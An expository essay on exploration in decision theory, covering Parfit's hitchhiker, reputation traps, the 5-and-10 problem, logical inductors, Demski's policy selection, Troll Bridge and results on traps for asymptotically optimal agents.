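Someone has to risk giving the first lift. A driver who passes only once won't, because others would get most of the benefit, but one who passes every day might. He expects to lose 19 on a single test lift, but has a 1 percent chance of finding a traveller who will bring him 80 on each later trip. That chance is worth 0.8 a trip, so the test is worthwhile if he expects at least 24 more trips. An occasional charitable driver would also help. If one driver in a hundred stops for anyone, the same use of Bayes' rule shows that the traveller needs at most two charitable lifts to convince the others. He would wait about 200 days on average for two such lifts.

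Caring about one's record can end trade. Ely and Välimäki (2003), in *Bad Reputation*, describe a mechanic whose customers can't tell what their cars need. Half the cars need a new engine and half need only a tune-up. A good mechanic wants to do the right repair, while a bad one always replaces the engine. Customers see which repairs the mechanic has done but not whether they were necessary. A wrong repair harms customers more than a right one benefits them.

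Suppose customers think there is a 20 percent chance that a mechanic is bad. If a good mechanic would repair honestly, one engine replacement raises this to 33 percent and a second raises it to 50 percent. Suppose also that nobody will hire him at 50 percent. At 33 percent, a good mechanic who cares about future business will then do a tune-up even on a car that needs an engine, which also proves that he isn't bad. Customers foresee this and stop hiring him at 33 percent. But then a single replacement at 20 percent would lose him all his business, so he is tempted to avoid replacements at that level too, and customers stay away. His concern for his reputation eliminates all the value of the trade. Ely and Välimäki also show that such losses are avoidable when all parties have long-run aims.

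Ely, Fudenberg and Levine (2004), in *When is Reputation Bad?*, identify two key conditions for this result. The short-lived players can decline to take part, and every action that would make them want to take part may also look like a sign of a bad type. Parfit's drivers can decline, but the action they want, paying, is a sign of a good type. An honest traveller therefore has no reason to do the wrong thing to protect his record, though he has difficulty starting one.

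Letting old entries disappear doesn't necessarily help the mechanic. *Bad Reputation Under Bounded And Fading Memory* models customers who see only recent periods. If they see many periods, a bad sign keeps customers away, and their absence keeps later customers away too. If they see only a few, the mechanic avoids a bad reputation, but only because customers never learn enough to change their decisions.

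Fudenberg, Levine, Ely and Välimäki wrote these papers long before Leong's post and did not make the comparison with stuck exploration. Both kinds of driver can leave a traveller in the desert indefinitely. If a traveller who has habitually refused to pay decides to pay from now on, a driver who reads intentions takes him to town the next day, but a driver who reads the record sees no change, and the traveller has to wait for someone willing to take him despite his record.

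If a traveller with a good record plans to refuse to pay once, a driver who reads intentions leaves him behind, but one who goes by his record takes him to town, where he refuses and learns that no police come. The next driver sees the refusal before deciding whether to stop.

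## Exploring whole policies instead of single actions

A driver who reads intentions responds to a traveller's policy, so the traveller might do better to experiment with policies than with actions. Researchers reached this idea while studying agents that can reason about their own program code. They found that such agents may need to explore even when they know everything about the world around them.

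### Why an agent that knows its own code explores

Suppose an agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill and wants only money. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, use this *5-and-10 problem* to show how self-knowledge can interfere with an easy choice. An agent that can read its own code may be able to work out what it will do. If it is certain it will take the five, it assigns probability zero to taking the ten, so its expected reward given that it takes the ten is 0/0, which is undefined.

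An agent that relies on proofs can go wrong too. Suppose it searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the five I get *x*, and if I take the ten I get *y*". If it finds one where *x* is greater than *y*, it takes the five, and otherwise it takes the ten. Now consider the statement "if I take the five I get 5, and if I take the ten I get 0". If the agent found a proof of this, it would take the five and get 5, so the first half would be true. The second half would also be true, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. A proof of the statement would therefore make it true. By Löb's theorem, anyone who can prove that a statement is true if it has a proof can also prove the statement itself. So an agent that searches for long enough finds the proof and takes the five, and thinking longer doesn't help because the proof is valid.

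Garrabrant and several colleagues had earlier designed *logical inductors*, which replace proof with probability. A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical and computational statements and improves them the longer it runs. It works like a betting market in which simple programs, called traders, buy and sell shares that pay $1 if a statement is true. A share's price is the probability assigned to the statement. Traders that exploit a pattern make money and gain more influence over prices. The algorithm sets prices so that no efficient trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. For a distant binary digit of pi, the price of "this digit is 1" should be about 50 cents until a trader has had time to calculate the digit.

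An agent with these probabilities can still keep taking the five, as Garrabrant showed in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (2017). The agent takes whichever bill has the higher expected reward conditional on taking it. Suppose one trader starts with most of the money and bets that the ten would bring less than the five. Each bet is void if the agent doesn't take the bill it concerns. The agent therefore takes the five. The trader's bets about the five are correct and its bets about the ten are void, so it loses nothing and can bet the same way in the next round. The agent is like the traveller who keeps paying all his life because he wrongly fears the police.

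One reader suggested making the market treat every action as at least slightly likely. Another answered that this isn't enough, since the trader loses money only if the agent takes the ten. A further comment conceded that building proofs into the inductor can solve this particular problem. The difficulty remains when the agent can't prove what its actions will lead to and has to learn from experience.

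The agent therefore has to take the ten occasionally, and epsilon-greedy exploration ensures that it does. The trader who bet against the ten loses money, and the agent learns to take the ten in all but a fraction epsilon of rounds. However, the agent must not be able to predict when it will explore, because it could then treat those rounds as a special case and ignore their results. One solution is a rule that makes the agent take a different action whenever it is too sure of what it will do.

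Accidental mistakes are a poor substitute for deliberate trials. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that always goes left and thinks it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It expects going right to be disastrous because it expects disaster from anything a damaged agent does. The expected reward of going right is no longer 0/0, but it is still useless for deciding whether a healthy agent should go right.

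### What an unforeseen trial leaves out

An agent that explores may take an action because it looks best or because the agent is experimenting, and a predictor may be able to foresee only the first kind of choice. Garrabrant changes the 5-and-10 problem so that the agent also gets a large bonus for being *predicted* to take the five. The predictor knows exactly as much as the agent does, so it can't tell when the agent will explore.

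Suppose the bonus is $100 multiplied by the predicted probability of taking the $5, and the agent explores in 1 percent of rounds. If it normally takes the $5, it gets $99 + $5 = $104. When it explores, the bonus stays the same and it gets $99 + $10 = $109. It concludes that the $10 is better and switches. The predictor now expects it to take the $10, so the agent usually gets $1 + $10 = $11. This is essentially Newcomb's problem, and the agent reaches the same kind of ratifiable but poor policy that Bell and colleagues found.

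Demski and Garrabrant give a more everyday example. An agent that sometimes explores applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer is an excellent judge of character or can read the agent's code. A single random theft may be impossible to foresee, or may seem too unusual to punish, so stealing looks profitable to the agent. But if the agent normally stole, the interviewer would see this and not hire it.

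In *Predictable Exploration* (2017), Demski makes the general objection that ordinary exploration shows an agent what happens when it takes an action unpredictably, but an agent that others predict needs to know what happens when it takes the action predictably. With the matching driver, for example, a traveller who normally pays and occasionally refuses learns that refusing saves 100, but not what would happen if he were known as someone who refuses.

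### Trials that others can foresee

The obvious remedy is to explore on a schedule that others can predict. Demski saw that if the agent can predict the schedule too, it is certain of its next action, and its estimates for the other actions are unreliable again.

An agent that explores by predictably trying single actions can also learn the wrong lesson in games. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. If the agent predictably cooperates, its opponent has no reason to do the same, so the opponent defects and the agent learns that cooperation is a mistake.

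Demski therefore proposed *policy exploration*, in which the agent tries out a whole policy and the predictor can foresee this. In the prisoner's dilemma, a policy could set the agent's probability of cooperating for each prediction about the opponent. His example is *NicerBot*, which cooperates with a probability slightly higher than its estimate of the probability that the opponent will cooperate. An opponent who foresees this policy has a reason to cooperate, because doing so makes the agent more likely to cooperate. The agent gets a good result and learns to use the policy more often. Two agents that follow it push each other towards full cooperation.

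Not every opponent would respond so well. Demski notes that simple agents built on logical inductors would defect against NicerBot. A shrewder opponent might deliberately defect until the agent adopts a policy of cooperating much more often than the opponent does. It could train the agent to adopt this policy by choosing which trials to reward. Parfit's driver can't do this because he follows a fixed rule, but a driver who could set his own fare might take only travellers who were prepared to pay 900. A traveller who learned from trials would settle on paying it, since losing 900 is better than losing 1,000.

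The agent may still foresee its own trials. To prevent this, Demski proposes that the agent choose its policy early, before it has calculated enough to predict whether it will explore. Anyone who calculates for longer can still predict whether the agent will explore.

### Choosing early and acting later

Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) turns this into a precise procedure. Let P*ₙ* be the probabilities that a logical inductor has reached by stage *n*. In round *n*, the agent first runs the inductor only to an early stage *f*(*n*), where *f* is a function that grows much more slowly than *n*, such as the logarithm. It uses those early probabilities to choose a policy. Then it runs the inductor to stage *n* and lets the policy determine how to act on the later probabilities:

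*m* = *f*(*n*)

best*ₙ* = the policy *p* in Π*ₙ* with the highest E*ₘ*[U(*x*) | *f*(*x*) = *m* and policy(*x*) = *p*]

policy*ₙ* = a random member of Π*ₙ* if the agent explores in round *n*, and otherwise best*ₙ*

A(*n*) = policy*ₙ*(P*ₙ*)

Here Π*ₙ* is the set of policies the agent considers, E*ₘ* is an expected value calculated from the probabilities at stage *m*, and A(*n*) is the action. If *f* is the base-2 logarithm, rounded down, the agent chooses its policy for round 1,500 at stage 10. At such an early stage, the inductor may not have sensible beliefs about a number as large as *n*. The second line therefore refers to an unspecified round *x* with the same early stage, which in this example is any round from 1,024 to 2,047.

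The third line makes the agent explore policies instead of actions. The agent draws a policy pseudo-randomly and can't predict the draw at stage *m*, so every policy has some chance of being the one it follows, and the expected values are well defined. A predictor who calculates well beyond stage *m* can work out which policy the agent has drawn.

The policy in the last line takes all the later probabilities as input, so an agent can choose it early and still account for what comes later. The policy could be "take the action that looks best at stage *n*" or "pay in town, however attractive refusing looks by then".

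The set of policies Π*ₙ* has to grow over time so that it eventually includes the best policy. But if it grows too fast, the agent will be comparing many policies on poor estimates, and the policy it rates highest will usually be one it overrates. Traders can profit by betting against all the top-rated policies, which lowers the estimates, provided new policies don't arrive too quickly for the traders to keep up. Demski thought a suitable growth rate probably exists, but he didn't work it out.

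He applies the procedure to *Agent Simulates Predictor*, a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor is weaker than the agent. The predictor must stop calculating at stage *g*(*n*), while the agent continues to stage *n*. By then the agent can repeat the predictor's whole calculation, so it knows whether the opaque box contains the million. If it chose its action at that point, it would take both boxes. Even the weaker predictor can learn this and would leave the box empty, so the agent would miss out on a million dollars because of its extra computing power.

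Under policy selection, the agent chooses its policy at stage *f*(*n*), before *g*(*n*). It doesn't yet know what is in the box, but it expects the predictor to respond to its policy, so it chooses to take one box and sticks to this after working out what the box contains. If the predictor fills the box whenever the probability of one-boxing is at least 95 percent, the agent takes one box just over 95 percent of the time. If the predictor puts in money in proportion to that probability, the agent always takes one box. The same choices are best with the threshold driver and the matching driver, respectively.

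According to a comment under *Predictable Exploration*, an agent that relies on proofs can't easily use this method. It would have to choose early enough for the predictor to prove what it will do, but late enough to have checked that the predictor's reasoning is sound, and there is probably no such moment. A logical inductor doesn't have to check the reasoning, because it can learn to trust a stronger reasoner whose answers keep turning out to be right.

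Demski's closest case to the hitchhiker is an agent whose creator wants someone to plant flowers. The creator reads the agent's code and runs it only if the agent will predictably plant them. Planting is a nuisance for the agent, but no worse than never having existed. An agent that selects its policy before it knows whether it exists will choose to plant flowers. If it starts with sensory data, or with facts from which it can deduce its own existence, the method may fail. Similarly, the traveller has to choose a policy before he takes it as given that he is in town.

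The procedure also fails in Troll Bridge, a problem in which a troll punishes the agent for exploring.

### One trial of each policy

In the hitchhiker game, trying out policies works like the randomised commitments proposed under Leong's post. If the driver foresees the agent's policy, one round of each is enough to find the better one, since paying yields −100 and refusing yields −1,000. The agent can test refusing without reaching town.

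The agent still doesn't find out whether refusing brings the police, but it no longer needs to know. With a perfect driver, an agent whose policy is to refuse loses 1,000 whether the police would fine it 500 or nothing. Knowing would matter only with a different driver, and then the agent could find out by trying the policy again.

However, the driver has to be able to foresee the trial. If the agent could keep its plan secret until it was in town, it would refuse to pay, lose nothing and conclude that refusing is the better policy. The driver's mistakes can also mislead the agent, but repeating the trials solves this. If he is right 99 percent of the time, an agent that tries each policy only once will rank them in the wrong order about one time in a hundred, and will see a tie about as often.

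Policy exploration also works with the threshold driver, where gradient methods fail. Suppose the agent tries paying with probabilities from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 10. It loses 1,000 with each of the first nine policies and gets a lift with the last two. After about ten trials of the 90 percent policy, it will probably have had a lift without paying, and can see that it pays less with this policy than by always paying.

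With more states, there are soon too many policies to try. In the earlier example with two actions in each of 20 states, an agent that tried a new policy every day would need almost 2,900 years to try them all. A learner that values actions needs only 40 estimates for the same problem, and it can improve each estimate regardless of what it does in the other states. Demski recognised that a logical inductor can't compare every possible rule for turning its beliefs into actions. He suspected that the agent could gain a lot from policies that depend on only a few key beliefs, but he had no method for picking them.

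Bell and colleagues also mention training a system to estimate a policy's expected reward from the policy itself. A trial of one policy can then improve the estimates for similar ones, so the agent doesn't need to try them all. They think this would in principle avoid the failures of learners that value actions, but that it remains to be seen whether it is practical. The approach could go wrong with the threshold driver, for example, because paying 89 percent of the time and paying 90 percent are very similar policies, but their average rewards are −1,000 and −90.

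### How early the agent should choose

The procedure does not specify *f*, and a card game that Demski and Garrabrant describe shows why the choice matters. Alice receives a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability *p* that the card is high, and Alice loses *p*² dollars. Bob's payoff gives him a reason to state his true belief.

If Alice's card is low, she can show it and lose nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, and she will lose a dollar whenever she has one, for an average loss of 50 cents. If she never shows her card, Bob always says one half and she always loses 25 cents. Never showing it is the better policy, but if Alice chooses after seeing a low card, she will show it.

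Suppose that a distant digit of pi decides the card, and Alice can calculate the digit if she thinks for long enough. She should choose her policy after she understands the game but before she calculates the digit. If *f* grows too slowly, she may choose before she understands what Bob is doing, and if it grows too fast, she will already know her card when she chooses.

An ordinary Bayesian agent could avoid this by choosing according to its prior, the probabilities it held before it made any observations. Garrabrant's second obstacle is that a logical inductor has no comparable starting point, because it learns mathematics and logic as it runs and its earliest probabilities may be nonsense. Policy selection uses an early stage of the inductor in place of the prior.

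Demski called the procedure "just a dirty trick" because it gives no guidance on choosing *f*. A slower *f* makes the agent behave well in more problems, but the agent takes longer to arrive at sensible policies. In the comments, Stuart Armstrong asked whether the agent could look for such problems at the very beginning and decide then how to handle them. Demski replied that the agent's initial beliefs wouldn't be good enough to recognise them.

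Richard Ngo later suggested adding another stage. The agent would use its beliefs at stage *f*(*f*(*n*)) to decide how to use its beliefs at stage *f*(*n*), and then use its beliefs at stage *f*(*n*) to decide how to act at stage *n*. Demski answered that it would be better to find a way to respect human intuitions about what an agent should disregard when it chooses a policy. An agent that disregards too much may hand control to beings that people don't think exist, while one that disregards too little may miss opportunities to cooperate with others who reason as it does.

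Martín Soto then argued that no rule could get this balance right in general. Extra stages better protect the agent from learning something too soon, but they also make its choices depend more on its earliest and least informed beliefs. To choose at the right moment, the agent would need to know which information it would be better off without. It could know this only if it happened to start with the right beliefs or had already thought it through, in which case it would have taken the information into account. Soto agreed with Demski that the sensible course is to study human starting beliefs and the problems that actually arise.

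Soto's argument is convincing against a rule for every possible problem, but a good choice may still exist in a particular one. That choice is easy in the hitchhiker game. The agent has to choose a policy after it understands the payoffs and the driver's habits but before the driver examines it, so it can choose at any time in the desert before he arrives.

### Learners that value policies

Some learners choose between policies without any early stage. Albert and Heiner (2001), in *An Indirect-Evolution Approach to Newcomb's Problem*, study a population of two types of agent. One type takes its own predictability into account when calculating expected utility and takes one box, while the other ignores it and takes both. The model matches agents at random with predictors who can observe their type, and evolution favours the one-boxers.

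If the same process worked on travellers, those who pay would lose 100 a day and those who refuse would lose 1,000, so the payers would spread. No traveller would have to try anything unusual, because each type would test its policy by following it. The population would learn, but the refusers would be left in the desert all their lives.

A single agent can learn in a similar way by repeating whatever has worked well before, a habit psychologists call the law of effect. *Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory* (Oesterheld, 2018) shows that an agent with this habit comes to follow evidential decision theory. In Newcomb's problem, taking one box has usually been followed by a million dollars, so the agent takes one box without having to consider what would have happened if it had done something else.

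What the hitchhiker learns depends on what it counts as one occasion. It learns to pay if it looks back over whole rounds, but to refuse if it looks back only over its visits to town and the driver has sometimes taken it there when it went on to refuse. Evidential theory likewise favors paying when applied to policies in the desert and refusing when applied to actions in town.

### Testing optimistic hypotheses

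Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, describe an agent that learns from trials without estimating the reward of options it doesn't take. In each round it chooses an option and estimates the reward it will get, on a scale from 0 to 1. It also considers a set of *hypotheses*, which are rules that give a recommended option for every round and a promised reward for taking it.

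Such an agent is rational, by their definition, if it meets two conditions. Its estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average in the long run. And if a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent expects to get, the agent must either raise its estimate or have good evidence against the hypothesis. To get this evidence, it has to follow the hypothesis's recommendation repeatedly, subtract the promised reward from the actual one each time, and add up the results. It may keep rejecting the hypothesis only if this total falls without limit.

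In the 5-and-10 problem, the hypothesis "take the ten and get $10" outbids an agent that takes the five and expects $5. The agent then has to test the hypothesis, and it gets the $10. Since this happens in every test, the agent can reject the hypothesis only finitely often. Eventually the agent must expect at least $10, and because it may not overestimate its reward, it must take the ten in almost every round. More generally, if the agent can easily identify an option that always brings at least a certain reward when taken, the agent's average reward ends up at least that high. Oesterheld and colleagues conclude from this that their agent learns to take one box in Newcomb's problem.

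They also show how to build such an agent, using an auction. Every hypothesis has an account and bids the reward it promises, or less if it can't afford that much. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and receives the actual reward. Hypotheses that promise too much run out of money, while accurate ones break even. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance that shrinks over time but whose total grows without limit, so even a discredited hypothesis can eventually afford another test. The agent needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it tests.

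We can rescale the rewards in the hitchhiker game so that a night in the desert is worth 0, a paid lift 0.9 and a free ride 1. Suppose the agent holds the auction in the desert, before the driver looks, and chooses between committing to pay and committing to refuse. The hypothesis "commit to paying and get 0.9" is always correct. The hypothesis "commit to refusing and get 1" sometimes accumulates enough money to win the auction, but each time the driver leaves the agent behind and the hypothesis loses that money. If its allowance in round *n* is 1/*n*, it wins about 15 times in the first million rounds. The agent pays in nearly all the others, so its average reward approaches 0.9.

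The agent doesn't need random exploration because it already explores by testing optimistic hypotheses. Oesterheld and colleagues consider this an advantage over maximising expected utility with a logical inductor, which works only if the agent randomises. They don't think rationality should require randomising, and they point out that some standard criteria that require it can lower the rewards an agent gets.

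The theory allows two such agents playing against each other to settle on almost any pattern of play that gives both of them more than they could guarantee for themselves. This includes cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, where many standard learning methods always end in defection, but nothing ensures that the agents will learn to cooperate.

The guarantees also cover only the reward in the current decision problem, not the effects of a choice on later ones. This matters if the agent holds its auction in town, where it can pay or refuse. With a driver who sometimes errs, refusing yields the promised reward of 1 on every visit to town, so the agent learns to refuse and spends most nights in the desert.

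If the driver can foresee the result of the auction, the agent gets stuck just as Leong's does. Once the hypothesis "refuse and get 1" has enough money to win, the driver leaves the agent in the desert. The auction in town doesn't take place, so the hypothesis keeps its money and would win the next day as well.

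## When the environment punishes exploring

Parfit's driver gives a lift to any traveller who will pay and leaves the others behind, whatever their reason for refusing. He leaves behind the curious traveller who plans to refuse just once as well as the habitual refuser. Other environments respond to the reason for an action, so the same action can turn out well when the agent takes it because it looks best, and badly when the agent takes it in order to learn.

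### Troll Bridge

Demski described the standard example in 2017 and credited most of the ideas to Sam Eisenstat. An agent can stay on its side of a river, which is worth 5, or cross a bridge, which is worth 10. A troll under the bridge knows the agent's program. If the agent crosses because its exploration rule is active, the troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0. An agent that crosses because it expects 10 gets 10 every time.

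Suppose an epsilon-greedy agent, with epsilon at 0.05, starts with estimates of 5 for staying and 2 for crossing. It crosses only when it explores, about once in twenty rounds, and every crossing ends in an explosion. With a learning rate of 0.5, its estimate for crossing falls to 1, then to 0.5, then to 0.25. It averages 4.75, less than if it had never explored. An agent that starts with an estimate of 8 for crossing soon crosses by choice, gets 10 and raises its estimate to 9. It averages 9.75, because it stays at home only when it explores.

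This agent carries out its trials and gets plenty of evidence, whereas an agent with stuck exploration gets none. The evidence is accurate for exploratory crossings but misleading about deliberate ones, and exploring more often only produces more explosions. The agent could keep separate records for the two kinds of crossing, but its estimate for deliberate crossings would stay at 2, so it would never cross deliberately.

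### How a good agent talks itself out of crossing

So far, whether the agent comes to refuse to pay has depended on its early estimates. Demski makes the more surprising claim that even an agent with good early estimates comes to refuse if it can reason about its own program. The argument uses Löb's theorem, as did the false proof in the 5-and-10 problem. The theorem applies to formal systems such as Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers.

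Write □P for "the system can prove P", and □P → P for "if P has a proof, then P is true". In these terms, the theorem is:

if the system proves □P → P, then it proves P

For example, let P be "0 = 1". Since P is false, proving □P → P amounts to proving that the system will never prove 0 = 1, which means it is consistent. By the theorem, a system that proved this would also prove 0 = 1. Therefore, only an inconsistent system can prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

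The theorem gives the agent a shortcut. To prove that crossing is bad, it only has to prove that crossing *would be* bad if a proof of this existed. Let C be the statement "if the agent crosses in round *n*, it gets 0". Demski's agent uses policy selection, so it chooses its policy at an early stage of a logical inductor. The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose that the inductor has a proof of C by that early stage.
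2. Suppose that the agent crosses anyway. Either it is exploring, or crossing looked best.
3. If the agent's beliefs respect the proof, it expects 0 from crossing and 5 from staying, so crossing did not look best. It must be exploring.
4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the agent gets 0.
5. So if C has a proof, C is true.
6. The agent can prove step 5 for itself, so by Löb's theorem it can prove C.

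From then on, the agent crosses only when it explores, and the troll blows up the bridge each time, so C is true, but only because the agent believes it.

Step 3 requires *n* to be large enough for the inductor's beliefs to be nearly consistent on such matters. An agent can delay finding the proof by choosing its policy at an earlier stage. But to arrive at sensible policies, it must use later and later stages as the rounds go on, so it eventually finds the proof.

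Demski presented this as a proof sketch that he had not checked in detail. Paul Christiano, a theoretical computer scientist, commented that he didn't believe the argument, though he hadn't thought it through carefully. He wanted more care over "sufficiently large" and the use of Löb's theorem. As a test case, he asked what happens if a trader who starts with 90 percent of the money in the inductor's market tries to make the agent cross.

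Demski answered that it depends on the type of inductor. If prices jump to certainty as soon as a proof appears, a proof that crossing is bad wipes out the trader at once, and step 3 holds. If prices move towards certainty quickly but not instantly, he would still be surprised by a different result, but he could see how the difference might block the proof. He agreed that someone should check this more thoroughly.

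### Later versions of the proof

Demski's later essay *Troll Bridge* works through several versions, again crediting the results to Eisenstat. Crossing safely is now worth 10, staying 0 and an explosion −10. The first agent acts only on what it can prove in Peano arithmetic. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and arithmetic is inconsistent. Suppose the agent has a proof that crossing brings −10, and crosses. Its program lets it cross only if it has also proved that crossing brings something better. Together the two proofs imply that it won't cross. But a consistent agent of this type can't prove in advance what it won't do, so arithmetic is inconsistent and the bridge blows up. By Löb's theorem, the agent can then prove that crossing brings −10, so it stays.

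Demski objects to this agent's certainty that the bridge would blow up, when it ought to be unsure. He doesn't object to its choice, since it can't prove that its own logic is consistent and so can't prove that the bridge is safe.

His second agent maximises expected utility. To keep its expected values well defined, it takes any action to which it assigns probability zero (a *chicken rule*). The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because of that rule. By the same argument, the agent concludes that crossing brings −10, so it refuses to cross. This time the choice itself looks wrong, because an agent that weighed the risks would cross if it thought its logic was probably sound and an explosion wasn't too bad. This agent refuses even if an explosion would reduce its utility by only 0.000001, because it is certain that crossing would cause one.

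The third agent explores at random, and the same argument applies to it. Demski adds that an exploring agent built on a logical inductor may cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 on nearly every crossing, and then find the proof and stop crossing. He omits the proof of this version, which is the closest to the one Christiano questioned.

Readers raised two technical objections. The first was that an agent with limited computing power might cross because it hadn't found the proof. Demski replied that versions of Löb's theorem exist for provers with limited resources, but that they need extra assumptions, since nothing guarantees that a limited search will find the right proof. The second was that the first version applies Löb's theorem while still supposing that the agent crosses, which isn't valid in general. Changing the order of the suppositions fixes this. In the 2017 sketch, the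 agent supposes first that the proof exists and then that it crosses, and it drops both suppositions before applying the theorem.

Another dispute was whether the agent reasons badly at all. As one reader put it, the agent thinks that if it crosses, it must have proved that its logic is sound, which only an unsound logic can do, so the bridge will blow up. Demski compared this to a chess player who sees that he can force checkmate in four moves by exposing his queen. The player thinks that only poor players expose their queens and that a poor player would bungle the checkmate, so he concludes that he shouldn't try. After a long exchange, Demski conceded that a foolish-looking move can be a good reason to expect more foolish moves. But he maintained that this reasoning is circular if the move looks foolish only because of the blunders the player expects to follow.

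He concluded that without something like a chicken rule, an agent's own proofs can lead it to take the five-dollar bill when it could have had ten, but with such a rule, they can still lead it not to cross the bridge. He thought we might have to accept that some agents are vulnerable to such reasoning.

### Whether the problem is fair

In *Musings on Exploration*, Appel argues that Troll Bridge is a poor argument against exploring, because someone could design a similar troll for almost any learner. If the agent explores at random, the troll blows up the bridge when it sees the random draw. Some algorithms overrate actions they haven't tried and occasionally take rare actions, and the troll can watch for either. Others score each action by combining its expected reward with the value of what the agent would learn from it, so the troll blows up the bridge when the value of learning is large.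 In each case, an agent that starts by badly underrating the bridge may never learn to cross. Appel suspects that people would fail too if the troll responded to the thought of doing something unusual just to see what happens.

Randomised trials are a basic tool for finding out what causes what, and the troll punishes agents for using them. Appel concludes that the problem is unfair and that nobody should expect a learner to do well on it. The problem also fails the fairness test that Yudkowsky and Soares applied to predictors, since the troll punishes agents for how they reach a decision.

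This is a good answer to the version with poor early estimates, and *Troll Bridge* makes a similar concession. Demski doesn't count an ordinary reinforcement learner as a real example, because it crosses if it starts optimistic. He also considers a harsher troll, who lets an agent cross only if it has a history of good crossings, so no agent can make the first one. He finds this case uninteresting because an agent that is punished every time it tries is right to stop.

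Appel's answer is weaker against the argument from Löb's theorem. In that argument, the agent may have crossed safely a thousand times, and it stops because of its own reasoning, even though the troll would still have let it cross if it had chosen to. Demski thinks the problem's fairness depends on whether it is unreasonable for such an agent to believe that its crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent. Some defenders of proof-based decision theory told him that the belief makes perfect sense and that the problem is therefore unfair.

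Appel at first thought that *Thompson sampling* had no exploration for a troll to target. An agent using this method assigns probabilities to several hypotheses about the world, draws one at random according to those probabilities, and acts as if it were true. A reader objected that the troll could target the randomness in what the agent believes for the moment. Appel replied that the troll relies on the agent having two separate reasons for crossing, and that Thompson sampling has only one decision rule. But he accepted that a modified troll would work if it blew up the bridge whenever crossing wasn't the agent's highest-ranked action.

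With Demski's original payoffs, suppose the agent assigns 80 percent probability to a world where crossing brings 0 and 20 percent to one where it brings 10. Crossing has an expected reward of 2, so staying ranks higher, but in one round out of five the agent draws the second world and crosses. The original troll finds no exploration step and lets the agent pass, so the agent gets 10 and crosses in every later round. The modified troll blows up the bridge, so the agent gets 0, rules out the world where crossing brings 10, and never crosses again.

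### Trials that can't be undone

The troll's victims live to play another round. In Yudkowsky's version of the hitchhiker story, the driver leaves an unreliable traveller to die, so one failed trial ends the learning. Suppose the traveller plans to refuse in 1 percent of rounds and the driver foresees every refusal. The traveller has a 37 percent chance of surviving 100 rounds and less than a 1 percent chance of surviving 500. Lowering the refusal rate over time helps him no more than it helped the agent with stuck exploration, because a single planned refusal kills him.

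A *trap* is a situation that an agent can enter but never leave. Appel's examples of actions nobody should explore include launching a nuclear arsenal, flying downward when already near the ground, and overwriting one's own program with random bits. Much work in reinforcement learning avoids the issue by assuming that the agent can always get from any state to any other.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, drop that assumption and study what a common standard of good learning then requires. An agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every environment that a computer program could describe, the difference

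(best value attainable from here) − (value of the agent's own policy)

shrinks to zero with probability 1. A *weakly* asymptotically optimal agent only has to make this difference shrink to zero on average over time.

The words "from here" make the standard easier to meet than it sounds. An agent in a trap meets it perfectly, because no policy would do better there. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, had already pointed out that an agent qualifies if it destroys itself on the first step and gets a reward of 0 from then on. They also presented Inq, the first agent known to meet the strong standard. Inq explores more when it expects to learn more, and its chance of exploring approaches zero over time. The proof requires that the agent not look further and further ahead as time passes.

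The 2020 paper proves that such agents are eventually destroyed or incapacitated. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the main assumption, called No Heaven, is that nothing the agent can do in the real environment will keep rewards close to 1 forever. The proof relies on a lemma called "Try Everything", which shows that if a recognisable situation keeps recurring, the agent must try every computable course of action in it infinitely often.

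Suppose the agent tries something ten times and never again. A program could describe a world that matches the real one through the tenth trial, but where an eleventh would earn the maximum reward forever after. The agent's experience is the same in both worlds, so it also stops at ten in the second and never gets that reward. An asymptotically optimal agent must do well in that world too, so it can't stop at ten or any other number.

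If a course of action has at least a probability *e* of destroying the agent, the agent's chance of surviving *k* separate attempts is at most (1 − *e*)^*k*, which falls to zero as *k* grows. The agent therefore either destroys itself or loses the opportunity to do so. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because a real-world agent with no way left to destroy itself would have lost most of its abilities. The result is slightly weaker for weakly optimal agents, because opportunities for destruction may continue if they become rare enough. Thompson sampling is weakly optimal in this setting, and the paper shows that it also leads to destruction or incapacitation, as does Inq.

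The theorem covers environments that respond to actions, so it applies to the traveller if he commits himself in the desert and the commitment counts as an action. With rewards rescaled as before, a paid ride is worth 0.9 and a free ride 1. If the driver predicts perfectly, nobody gets a free ride, so No Heaven holds. A traveller who has paid ten thousand times still can't rule out that committing one more time to refuse would bring a lifetime of free rides. If he is asymptotically optimal, he eventually tries it and dies.

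One author wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, but it bothered him that he might be missing out.

A Bayesian agent that maximises expected reward can leave such questions open. In an example from the same paper, one action always brings a reward of 0.5. Another brings 0 at first but may bring 1 from some unknown time onwards, and the agent assigns a probability of 1/2 to that time never coming. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action at the start raises the expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets 0, the probability that it will ever bring 1 falls to 1 in 103. Trying it again would have an expected value of at most about 0.455, so the agent gives up, which Cohen and colleagues consider reasonable.

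### Whether an agent would keep its exploration step

Appel thinks an agent able to rewrite its own program would remove any step that forces it to explore. His model is AIXI, an idealised Bayesian agent that considers every computable environment. AIXI expects more utility from its own policy than from the same policy with random exploration added. It still explores when it thinks an action is not a trap and expects to gain more utility from the information than it loses in the trial. Appel prefers this to exploring on schedule, and he objects that the usual setting for logical inductors scores each round separately, so it can't represent a trap.

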